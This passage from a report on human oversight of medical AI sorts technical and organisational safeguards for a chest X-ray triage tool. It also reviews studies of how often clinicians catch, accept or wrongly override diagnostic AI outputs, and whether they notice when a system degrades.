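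Who is responsible for a measure, as distinct from whether it is technical or organisational, affects how quickly a hospital can fix a problem with it. A hospital may be able to change a badly chosen alert threshold the same afternoon, but it has to persuade the manufacturer to change a badly designed override button.

### Hard cases

If nobody has permission to press a working stop button, the technical measure is in place but the organisational one, authority to use it, is missing. A short memo from the head of department could grant that authority. The radiologist in section one had the opposite problem, because the override button only filed a comment, and no memo would have fixed that. The Polish employment advisers had a problem close to the first one, since their managers discouraged or forbade overrides. According to the EDPS, they also had too much work, too little training and no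 clear guidance on when to override, and the screen made it hard to judge whether the algorithm's classification suited the person in front of them. An inspector who checked only that an override existed would not have found these problems.

An alert threshold set by the hospital is also a technical measure, since it would apply to the agency radiologists too, but its effects are partly organisational. In the earlier table, 100 of the 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung. If a lower threshold raised sensitivity from 94% to 97% but cut specificity from 91% to 85%, the software would miss 3 of those 100 patients instead of 6. False alarms would rise from 81 to 135, and total flags from 175 to 232. Somebody has to check the 57 extra flags, so if the hospital changes the threshold without looking at the rota, staff may give each flag less attention, which could cancel out the gain in sensitivity.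 Deciding who may change the threshold is itself an organisational measure.

Training by the manufacturer is an organisational measure, because it changes what staff know and would be lost when they left. It fits Article 14(3) awkwardly, because the manufacturer has not built it into the system and the hospital does little to implement it beyond giving staff time to attend. If the software stays locked until each user passes a short test, the lock is a technical measure, and the agency radiologists would have to pass the test before they could start.

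Cognitive forcing means making the clinician record a judgement before seeing the system's output. The measure is technical if the image viewer withholds the flag until the radiologist has entered a finding. It is organisational if a protocol tells radiologists to make up their minds first but the flag is already visible, so the measure depends on their restraint.

The EDPS describes both versions without using the term. It mentions asking operators for a prior decision in its advice on training, which makes this an organisational measure. Elsewhere it suggests that auditors assess whether the system should reveal its output only on request, or only after the operator has recorded a decision. It limits prior decisions to tasks that are not time-sensitive, and adds that they make automation bias easier to detect. Anyone can compare the radiologist's judgement before seeing the flag with her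 later report.

Even the technical version has gaps. A radiologist in a hurry can type "normal" for every scan to unlock the result. With a triage tool, the order of the list also reveals the result, because a radiologist who sees that a routine scan has moved to the top knows the software flagged it. To withhold the output completely, the hospital would have to stop reordering the list, which is what it bought the tool to do.

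The last case is a performance dashboard with no assigned reader. It is a technical measure, but it provides no oversight by itself. Gaube and colleagues stress that oversight "does not arise incidentally" and that someone has to give named people the role. But in working through an example of AI in hiring, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Sending a dashboard link to the whole radiology department carries the same risk.

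### Does each kind need the other?

It is common to claim that technical and organisational measures only work together. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Oversight reduces harm only if a person notices a problem and acts on it.
2. To notice and act, the person needs information and controls, which the software has to supply.
3. The person also needs time, skill and authority, which the organisation has to supply.
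4. More of what the software supplies does not make up for a lack of what the organisation supplies, or the other way round.
5. Therefore each kind of measure fails without the other.

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening, and they judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

The third step has the best support from real cases. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and sent debt notices automatically. Staff were supposed to review the notices, and the EDPS says that in theory they had the power and the understanding to override them. Many processed them without a proper review because management set volume targets, and a better interface would hardly have changed that.

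The EDPS also gives a medical example, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. According to the EDPS, the system sometimes recommended unsafe treatments and the provider relied on oncologists to catch them, but many had neither the time nor the tools to do so. The EDPS cites only a blog post on Medium for this, so the case is weaker evidence than Robodebt. It chose both cases as illustrations, and they cannot show how often oversight fails in this way.

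Organisational measures can work without technical ones when the clinician sees the evidence directly and her ordinary report has the final say. A radiologist reading a chest X-ray has the same image as the software and can overrule it by writing a different report. She needs no special display or button, only the time and the duty to look. Gaube and colleagues mark oversight technology as optional in their framework, but not people or organisation. Organisational measures are less likely to be enough for a sepsis score. A nurse cannot easily recalculate a number that the software derived from dozens of entries in the record, so she depends much more on what the software shows her.

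Another objection is that some technical limits seem to need no overseer. Software can reject images it was not built for, such as a child's X-ray or a side view, even when nobody is watching. The EDPS argues that making operators aware of a system's limitations is not enough, and that the system should also have safeguards that stop it from operating beyond its intended function.

Rejecting an image prevents harm, but it is not human oversight under the definition given by Gaube and colleagues, because no person monitors or intervenes. They treat oversight as one layer of a larger system for managing risk. The distinction is partly about terminology, and a hospital that wants fewer injured patients should want the safeguard whether or not it counts as oversight.

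A more practical reply is that the rejected scan still needs a radiologist. If it looks the same on the list as a scan the software analysed and did not flag, staff may assume it is probably clear. The safeguard also covers only the kinds of unsuitable image that developers anticipated, and the EDPS notes that systems often cannot reliably assess their own limits. The objection is right that not every technical measure needs an overseer, but software that leaves the final judgement to a clinician still depends on the hospital to make that judgement possible.

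### The "Keeping an Eye on AI" framework

Gaube and colleagues developed their framework after a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The framework includes a template that an organisation fills in for each system. One of their worked examples is software that checks head CT scans for bleeding and stroke.

The template separates the task layer, in which clinicians use the software to read scans, from the oversight layer, in which people watch over that work. A radiologist can belong to both layers, as a user when she reads a scan with the software's help and as an overseer when she corrects its result. The template's questions about the oversight layer cover the technology, the personnel and the organisation, which correspond to technical measures, the operator's profile and organisational measures.

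The oversight layer divides into real-time, systemic and compliance levels. At the compliance level, regulators and compliance officers enforce the law and contracts. Overseers at every level follow the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. In the head CT case, a radiologist might decide that a wrong output endangers a patient and change the report. A governance committee that sees a pattern of errors might limit the software to certain patient groups. The clinical lead might suspend it for the affected conditions and report the problem to the manufacturer.

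The technology for real-time oversight consists of heat maps, boxes and confidence scores inside the usual image viewer, with as few extra clicks as possible. The case also lists ways this technology can fail, such as misleading heat maps or images that never reach the AI server. Systemic oversight uses dashboards, logs of how clinicians responded to outputs, and tools for replaying cases. Senior radiologists and safety staff review the results regularly, for example weekly or monthly, and have the authority to suspend the software.

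The head CT case is less satisfying on working conditions. For real-time oversight, it lists time pressure, interruptions and high workload as constraints, as if they were fixed features of a radiology department, whereas the EDPS says that organisations should provide enough time. The case does allow a systemic review to identify workload as a cause of errors and to change how the department works, but a hospital that filled in only the real-time part could record its overload without doing anything to reduce it.

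The evidence for the template is thin so far. Gaube and colleagues applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and radiology, and report that it brought out risks they might otherwise have overlooked. They filled it in themselves, using their own expertise in each field. This suggests the template is usable, but does not show that a hospital using it would catch more wrong outputs.

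### Sorting the measures for a collapsed-lung detector

The table below applies the same ideas to the triage tool from section one, which flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and moves those scans up the list. It reuses parts of the head CT case where the two are similar. It leaves out boxes and heat maps, because triage software in the United States may not point to a location in the image. It also leaves out the rejection of unsuitable images, because that needs no overseer, but it includes the label that such images should carry.

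| Measure | Kind | Who carries it out | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker on each scan that the software has moved up | Technical | Manufacturer | Staff do not realise that the list is out of order |
| Separate label for scans the software did not analyse | Technical | Manufacturer | A rejected or lost scan passes for an unflagged one |
| Note of known weaknesses next to the result | Technical | Manufacturer | The radiologist trusts the software on small collapses that it tends to miss |
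| Alert threshold | Technical | Hospital, within the manufacturer's limits | Too many misses, or more false alarms than staff can check |
| Viewer that withholds the flag until the radiologist records a finding | Technical | Manufacturer builds it; hospital turns it on | The radiologist accepts the result without reading the scan |
| Override that corrects the result in every connected system | Technical | Manufacturer and hospital IT department | The emergency department acts on the old result |
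| Off switch that restores the order of arrival | Technical | Manufacturer | A faulty tool goes on reordering the list |
| Dashboard that compares outputs with final diagnoses | Technical | Manufacturer builds it; hospital connects its records | Nobody can count the misses |
| Rule that a radiologist reads every scan within a set time | Organisational | Hospital | A patient whom the software missed waits at the bottom of the list |
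| Enough reading time for each scan | Organisational | Hospital | The radiologist skims the unflagged scans |
| Written authority to overrule the software or switch it off | Organisational | Hospital | Staff see an error and leave it |
| Training on the software's typical mistakes | Organisational | Manufacturer teaches; hospital frees staff to attend | The radiologist does not recognise a typical mistake |
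| Named person who reads the dashboard every month | Organisational | Hospital | Sensitivity falls and nobody notices |
| Agreed route for reporting faults, with a deadline for a reply | Organisational | Hospital and manufacturer | A known fault stays in the software |

Several measures only work in pairs. The dashboard needs a named person to read it, the off switch needs someone with the authority to use it, and the viewer that withholds the flag achieves little if the radiologist has no time to form an opinion first. Often the manufacturer is responsible for one measure in a pair and the hospital for the other, so each can do its own part properly and still leave the patient unprotected.

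Of the 1,000 patients in the earlier example, the software misses 6, whose scans are among the 825 it does not flag. The main protection for those patients is the rule that a radiologist reads every scan. She reads about 138 unflagged scans for each missed collapse, with nothing on the screen to suggest which one it is. The hospital has to staff this work, and no feature in the product can replace it.

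### The Spanish guideline

AESIA's (2025) guideline on human oversight instead goes through Article 14 and states what the provider and the deployer must do for each measure. The provider builds the monitoring interface, and the deployer uses it. The provider writes guides on how to govern the system, and the deployer adapts them to its structure. The deployer decides how much autonomy the system has, and the provider builds the mechanisms that make that level possible. The guideline is not legally binding and predates the July 2026 amendments.

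AESIA's guideline is more useful than the head CT case for deciding which party is responsible for each measure. Gaube and colleagues group system designers with senior radiologists and safety teams, without saying which of them work for the hospital. AESIA lists 32 documents that the parties might prepare, 20 of them assigned to the provider, 11 to the deployer and one to both. However, the guideline covers the overseer's working day in much less detail. Its governance model includes roles, procedures, risk management and training, but not review time or fear of reprisal, on which the EDPS gives advice.

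AESIA's most concrete proposal against automation bias is a "forced error" mode, in which the software deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether users notice. Supplying the function is a technical measure for the provider, and running the exercise before launch and during training is an organisational measure for the deployer. AESIA wants the mode available only in test environments, because it could cause a real mistake in live use. AESIA's list of documents includes a manual for the function but no record of how users performed.

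The EDPS is more open to testing people during live work. It recommends techniques like Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at security checkpoints and immediately tells the screener whether they spotted them. The two positions may be compatible, since a hospital could put an old X-ray with a wrong result on the live list without any current patient's diagnosis depending on it. But this would still take up reading time, and a fake urgent scan could delay a real one.

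AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems and is wary of a human on the loop, because harm may be difficult to reverse. The collapsed-lung detector only partly fits that advice because, like any triage tool, it has a human in the loop for the diagnosis but not for the order of the list.

Insulin delivery is a better test because both documents use it as an example. In AESIA's version, the system proposes a dose and a doctor validates or adjusts it before the patient receives it. AESIA says its examples are for teaching and do not describe real experience. Gaube and colleagues describe a system that adjusts background insulin continuously, often while the patient is asleep. The patient is the main overseer, relying on alarms and able to suspend delivery, and clinicians typically review the data every quarter. No doctor could approve every adjustment, so a hospital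 that followed AESIA's example literally would have to give up the automation that makes the device useful.

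## Whether clinicians notice a wrong output in a single case

Whichever measures a hospital adopts, a clinician still has to recognise a wrong output. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that keeping a human in the loop relies on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians some wrong outputs and counting how many they accept. A hospital also needs to know how often clinicians override a right output with a wrong answer.

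### When a check reduces the number of errors

Suppose software gives a yes-or-no output, such as whether a head scan shows a bleed, and a clinician can override it. Whether her check helps depends on three rates:

- e is the share of outputs that are wrong.
- d is the share of wrong outputs that she overrides.
- f is the share of right outputs that she overrides.

With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always corrects an error, and overriding a right one always creates an error. The error rate after the check is therefore e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f. This is lower than the original rate, e, only if

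e·d > (1 − e)·f

That is, she must correct more errors than she introduces. The table applies this to a clinician who reviews 1,000 cases and overrides 40% of wrong outputs and 3% of right ones.

| | Software wrong in 10% of cases | Software wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before the check | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the clinician corrects | 40 | 8 |
| Errors the clinician introduces | 27 | 29 |
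| Errors after the check | 87 | 41 |

The clinician performs equally well in both columns, but she reduces the first system's errors and doubles the second's. Even if she caught all 20 of the second system's wrong outputs, she would increase the total number of errors because she would introduce 29 new ones. To break even while catching 40% of the wrong outputs, she could override only about 1 in 120 right outputs.

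The rates at which clinicians reject wrong outputs and right outputs both vary with the system, because some outputs, such as sepsis scores, are harder to check than others. The two rates probably also rise and fall together, since a clinician who distrusts the software will reject more of both. Telling staff to be more sceptical could therefore make decisions worse overall.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians reject AI output too often. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a keynote in which Pranav Rajpurkar, who leads a medical AI laboratory at Harvard, described his team's study of 227 radiologists interpreting chest X-rays. The AI model alone outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but showing them its output did not improve their performance on average. His team found that this was because the radiologists gave the output too little weight, which he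 calls automation neglect.

Counting errors also treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. In the earlier example of 1,000 chest X-rays, the collapsed-lung software missed 6 patients and raised 81 false alarms, making 87 errors. Suppose a radiologist rejects 60 of the false alarms but also 5 of the 94 correct flags, and finds none of the patients the software missed. Total errors fall to 32, but 11 patients go undiagnosed instead of 6. If missing one patient is worse than raising 12 false alarms, her review does more harm than good.

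### A trial with planted errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether doctors catch a language model's mistakes, a trial published in NEJM AI in 2026 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

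Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors 75 minutes each to diagnose six vignettes (short written descriptions of a patient). The doctors could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to a control group, which received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, they added deliberate errors to the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

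The control group scored 84.9% on average and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the control group and 76.1% in the other group, an adjusted gap of 18.3 percentage points.

These averages understate the effect of a planted error, because they include the three vignettes without errors. If the doctors did as well on those three as the control group did, their first-choice accuracy on the other three was about 62%. Some of those correct diagnoses may have come from doctors who never saw the wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

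The trial cannot show whether training helps, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have done just as badly or much worse, so the result is not evidence against training, though it is sometimes taken that way. It does show that a 20-hour course is not sufficient, and 20 hours is probably more than most hospitals would give staff before introducing a new tool.

There are other reasons for caution. The sample was small, and the registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, but the results cover 44. The patients were fictitious, so participants could not examine them or wait for test results. Half of the vignettes contained an error, a much higher rate than a hospital would accept from software in use.

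### Automation bias or misinformation?

Qazi and colleagues conclude that the wrong recommendations lowered performance by inducing automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that misinformation in general has this effect. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter may well do worse too, but that would not be automation bias.

The trial cannot isolate the effect of automation, because both groups knew that their advice came from ChatGPT. That would have required another group that received the same errors from a supposed colleague. The trial also had no group without advice. For the doctors given planted errors, three bad recommendations replaced three sound ones, so part of the gap between the groups may come from the loss of good advice.

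Rodman and Zwaan want researchers to ask whether a clinician and a model together do better than human reasoning alone, according to *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, a summary of their 2026 article in BMJ Quality & Safety. Qazi's trial had no unaided group, so its results cannot show this.

The objection may well be right about the cause, since nobody has shown otherwise. The cause matters when a hospital chooses a remedy, because a warning about over-relying on computers would not address the whole problem if a confident colleague misleads doctors just as easily. It matters less when judging oversight. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch wrong outputs has a problem whenever they accept one, whether they defer to machines in particular or to any plausible advice. Qazi's group has since run a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning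 Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), on a possible remedy.

### Knee scans read with and without AI

Unlike Qazi's trial, an older experiment compared clinicians' readings with and without AI. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for ruptures of the anterior cruciate ligament, one of the main ligaments of the knee. Each clinician read the same 200 MRI scans twice, 14 days apart, once with the AI's diagnosis and its confidence and once without, in random order.

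Accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it. The clinicians made 290 errors in the assisted round, and Wang and colleagues attributed 132 of them (45.5%) to automation bias. They counted an error as automation bias when a clinician who had diagnosed the case correctly alone gave a wrong diagnosis with the AI's incorrect one on the screen.

The 45.5% figure is the share of errors due to automation bias among those that remained when clinicians used the AI. The clinicians had made about 1,020 errors when reading alone, and an AI that removes most other errors will raise that share even if clinicians are no more easily misled than before. The figure does not by itself show that the check failed, although *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on liability for AI, cites it as an example of the AI Act's provision on automation bias failing in just the way that lawmakers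 anticipated.

Wang and colleagues break down all 8,000 assisted readings, which allows a better test using the condition for a useful check. The table gives their percentages as counts per 1,000 readings.

| | Clinician's final diagnosis right | Clinician's final diagnosis wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 903 | 6 | 909 |
| AI wrong | 61 | 30 | 91 |
| Total | 964 | 36 | 1,000 |

The clinicians corrected 61 of the AI's 91 errors, so d was about 67%. They changed 6 of its 909 right answers to wrong ones, so f was about 0.7%. Their checks reduced the number of errors from 91 to 36, which is an impressive result, although people mostly cite the study as a warning.

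Some of the apparent over-reliance here may be ordinary inconsistency. In about 0.8% of readings, the clinician diagnosed wrongly alone but correctly with the AI, even though the AI was wrong. Its advice can hardly explain those corrections. People who read the same difficult scan twice sometimes change their minds, so some of the 132 errors would probably have occurred without any AI.

The clinicians and the AI also tended to make errors on the same scans. When reading alone, the clinicians were wrong on about 23% of the readings where the AI was wrong, compared with 12% where it was right. This limits how many AI errors a human check can catch, since a clinician who would have misread the scan anyway is less likely to correct the software.

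Less experienced readers gained more from the AI, but it also misled them more often. Across 200 scans, the AI corrected an average of 4 errors per sports medicine expert and misled each expert an average of 1.6 times. For each orthopaedic doctor without sports medicine training, it corrected an average of 36 errors and misled the doctor 4.5 times.

Before the test, Wang and colleagues showed the clinicians examples of right and wrong AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on the AI completely, especially when its confidence was low. Even so, misleading outputs were most common in a range where the displayed confidence was only 25%. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all 20 denied that the AI had misled them. A hospital may therefore be unable to detect over-reliance by surveying its staff.

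Wang and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the software withheld its diagnosis on the 16 scans where it was most likely to mislead. Misleading events would fall by 41.7%, but total errors would fall by only 8.6%. They calculated this from the existing readings, without a new test.

The setting was very different from a clinic. The clinicians answered one question about each scan, spending an average of 14 seconds without the AI and 9 seconds with it, and no patient's care depended on the answer. Two of the researchers worked for Beijing Yizhun Medical AI, and three had a patent related to the model.

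### Wrong suggestions during a consultation

A language model that suggests diagnoses is harder to check, because a doctor can reject a wrong suggestion and still be wrong. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, studied such a model in 260 spoken consultations. Thirteen family doctors from the Madrid health service each saw 20 simulated patients, played by a language model with a voice. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, a separate AI assistant showed the doctor possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, the assistant ran in the background without showing the doctor its suggestions.

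At the end, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, these included the correct one in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it. The assistant added about 35 seconds to a consultation of five and a half minutes.

The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations in which the doctor could see it. In 29 of those 51 (57%), the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion. When the assistant ran in the background and the doctor could not see its advice, it was wrong in 47 consultations, and in 19 of those (40%) the doctor independently made the same wrong diagnosis. Much of the agreement therefore reflects cases that mislead both doctors and software, and the 57% figure alone would exaggerate over-reliance.

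The adjusted difference between the two conditions was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to +36.8 (P = .09). These results are compatible with either no over-reliance or a great deal of it. Cusacovich and colleagues call the difference a possible signal, which seems fair.

Their counts also allow a rough estimate of how often doctors corrected a wrong suggestion. With the assistant visible, 79 first diagnoses were correct, and 73 matched a correct suggestion. If those 73 are all among the 79, doctors gave the right diagnosis first in only 6 of the 51 consultations where the assistant was wrong. The same subtraction for the consultations without visible advice gives 14 of 47. Doctors who could see the assistant's suggestions also did not give 16 of the 89 correct ones as their first diagnosis.

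On these figures, the doctors corrected 6 errors and introduced 16, so for the first diagnosis the check failed the condition. The numbers are small, and Cusacovich and colleagues' exploratory comparison found no significant difference between the assisted doctors and the assistant alone. The calculation still shows why the condition is stricter for a diagnosis than for a yes-or-no output. The doctors rejected 22 wrong suggestions but in most of those cases seem to have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

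The benefit was concentrated in the hardest quarter of cases, where the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points. In the easiest quarter, doctors did about 8 points worse with it. This would be worrying if confirmed, since most primary care consultations are not hard to diagnose. However, Cusacovich and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis. They defined a hard case as one that unassisted doctors got wrong, and a case on which those doctors happened to do badly leaves more room for improvement.

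They also deliberately chose difficult cases and barred the doctors from using reference works in either condition, which may have made the assistant look more useful than it would be in an ordinary surgery. Pinilla is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### Experience and wrong advice on mammograms

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced the best-known figures on automation bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each image, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

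The table gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly. The last column estimates from those shares how many of the final 40 a typical member of the group would rate correctly. The suggestions were right for 28 of those 40.

| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Estimated correct ratings out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 24.7 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 25.7 |
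| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28.5 |

Experience clearly helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating for more than half of the images with a wrong suggestion. The estimates in the last column show that they did only slightly better than the suggestions alone, and that the other two groups would have done better to copy every suggestion, including the 12 wrong ones. Those groups' f was as much a problem as their d, since they departed from about one right suggestion in five.

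This test is harsh on the radiologists in some ways. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be hard to tell apart, so a rating scored as wrong does not necessarily mean a missed cancer. The study also compares right advice with wrong advice, as Qazi's trial did, and includes no images read without advice. So some of the fall from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers may be due to difficult images they would have misjudged anyway.

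Similar findings exist for other kinds of image. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. It also cites a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved overall performance but misled readers on hard cases. The review found no comparable experiment for live ultrasound scanning.

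Researchers usually include many errors in these experiments, because otherwise they would need thousands of readings to observe a few mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for bulging arteries on 20 brain scans, half of which carried at least one false AI finding. A participant who spots an early error may become more suspicious than she would be at work, where the software might be right for days at a time. If so, the experiments overstate d, and probably f as well. It is hard to say which would change more in practice.

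### Better than the clinician, or better than the software?

Most published studies of clinicians working with AI report benefits. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies from January 2015 to October 2025, and 121 of them (86%) reported positive findings. More than half of the 140 concerned diagnosis. This body of evidence is much larger than the handful of experiments with wrong outputs and should not be ignored.

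Many of the studies took place in controlled settings, and relatively few measured what happened to patients. About 87 of them compared clinicians working with and without AI, and 76 of those reported positive outcomes. However, a positive finding could mean several things, including that clinicians worked faster or liked the tool. Strong and colleagues warn against reading the 86% as an estimate of how well collaboration works.

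Even those 76 mostly measure whether clinicians do better with the software than without it, which matters for adoption. To evaluate oversight, researchers must test whether the software's output is better after a clinician has checked it, so they must also measure the software alone. Strong and colleagues found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and only 36 of these also reported how the AI performed by itself.

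A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled over 100 experiments from many fields, mostly with AI that was not generative. Humans with AI outperformed humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). But they did worse by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) on the stricter comparison, against whichever of the human or the AI performed better alone in each experiment.

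The average combines two opposite results. Humans and AI together did better than either alone when humans outperformed the AI, but adding a human lowered performance when the AI outperformed humans. The condition for a useful check would predict this, because a human working with a more accurate AI has few errors to correct and many right answers she could wrongly change.

The same team has since built a system that searches for new experiments and updates the analysis automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none of them in the earlier set. Humans with AI again outperformed humans alone, by 0.53, and fell short of the better of humans alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched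 for the papers and extracted the data, and the team checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

Part of the shortfall in both analyses may be a statistical artefact, because picking the better of two measured scores in each experiment tends to select one that chance has inflated. Results also varied very widely between experiments, and neither analysis is specific to medicine, so a hospital cannot use either to estimate the loss for its own radiologists.

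A medical trial does show the same pattern, though. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some doctors a language model in addition to their usual resources and others only the usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the results for the 50 doctors who took part. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with only the usual resources. The doctors either overruled good answers or did not ask in a way that produced them, and in both cases their involvement lowered accuracy on these vignettes.

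Language models have improved a great deal since the trials in Pakistan and Spain, which both used GPT-4o. A better model gives doctors fewer wrong answers to accept, which should reduce the harm from automation bias. But it also makes the condition harder to meet, because doctors have to be right nearly every time they disagree with the model.

Some doctors have concluded that human checking may have to end. An essay published in JAMA in August 2026 argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms the two together. According to Medical Economics, the essay raises the possibility that doctors who oversee AI could make care worse in some fields. The meta-analyses lend this some support, but they measure average performance, and a hospital may reasonably accept a few more false alarms to avoid one missed bleed. Vignettes also give the doctor and the model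 the same written facts, whereas a doctor on a ward can see changes in the patient, such as skin that has turned grey.

The knee study is a counterexample to the essay's rule even on average accuracy. The 15 orthopaedic doctors without sports medicine training were right on 79.0% of the scans when reading alone, and the AI was right on about 91%. With the AI, the doctors reached 95.5%, because they could often tell when it was wrong and rarely overruled it when it was right. This was one laboratory study with a simple question and a display of the AI's confidence, and the mammography figures show that clinicians can do far worse. To find out which of the two results its own department resembles, a hospital would have to compare the software's outputs and the clinicians' final decisions with the patients' eventual diagnoses. The software's accuracy alone or a count of overrides would not be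 enough.

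## Whether anyone notices that the system itself has gone wrong

A clinician who overrides a wrong output protects one patient, but she may not know that the software now makes twice as many mistakes as it did last month, or that it never worked well in her hospital. Finding that out requires checking the system's performance across many cases.

### What one clinician can see

Each clinician sees only a small part of what the software does and often learns the true diagnosis late or never. The patient moves to another ward or goes home, and a missed cancer may be found two years later at a different hospital. Even when clinicians learn the outcome, they can't easily tell whether a series of errors comes from a fault in the software or from chance.

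Suppose software is normally wrong in 10% of cases and a fault raises that to 20%. A clinician counts the errors among cases whose true diagnosis she knows, and raises the alarm if the count reaches a threshold. In the table, the threshold is a count that she would reach less than 5% of the time if the error rate were still 10%.

| Confirmed cases | Errors needed to raise the alarm | Chance of a false alarm (error rate still 10%) | Chance of catching the fault (error rate now 20%) |
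|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 or more | 4% | 37% |
| 50 | 10 or more | 2% | 56% |
| 100 | 16 or more | 4% | 87% |

With 20 confirmed cases, she would miss the fault more often than not. She needs 70 to 80 confirmed cases for an 80% chance of catching it. If she learns the outcome for one patient a week, that takes about a year and a half, and she has to keep a written tally throughout.

Missed diagnoses take even longer to count, because they occur only in patients who have the condition. Suppose the sensitivity of the collapsed-lung tool from section one falls from 94% to 84%. Detecting that drop by the same standard would take about 60 patients with a confirmed collapsed lung. If one patient in ten has the condition, that means tracing the final diagnoses of about 600 people.

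All this assumes that the clinician can only count. A fault might also be so gross that an attentive person would simply notice it.

### A heart-sound AI that got steadily worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether 48 participants, whom they call physicians, would notice an AI system malfunctioning. Each participant used the system to help classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and the picture of the sound wave also came from different recordings, as an extra clue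 that something was badly wrong.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's recommendation before they classified the sound. The other half had to record their own classification first and could revise it after seeing the recommendation. Schlicker and colleagues expected requiring this first classification, a form of cognitive forcing, to help.

| Stage | AI right | AI's errors in ten recordings | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
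|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81.45% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 miss | Better than the AI, worse than unaided |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 misses | Better than the AI, worse than unaided |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 misses | 58.33% |

In the first stage, the participants' review raised the error rate from the AI's 10% to almost 19%, a familiar problem when people check accurate software. In the last stage, all of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and the participants rejected 58% of them. That was a useful amount of correction, but they would have done better without the AI. The comparison comes from the cognitive forcing group's first answers, which were unaided and did not change significantly in accuracy over the four stages. These participants could still classify the sounds, but they gave up right answers after seeing wrong advice.

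The AI had just been wrong ten times in a row, but after the session only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline.

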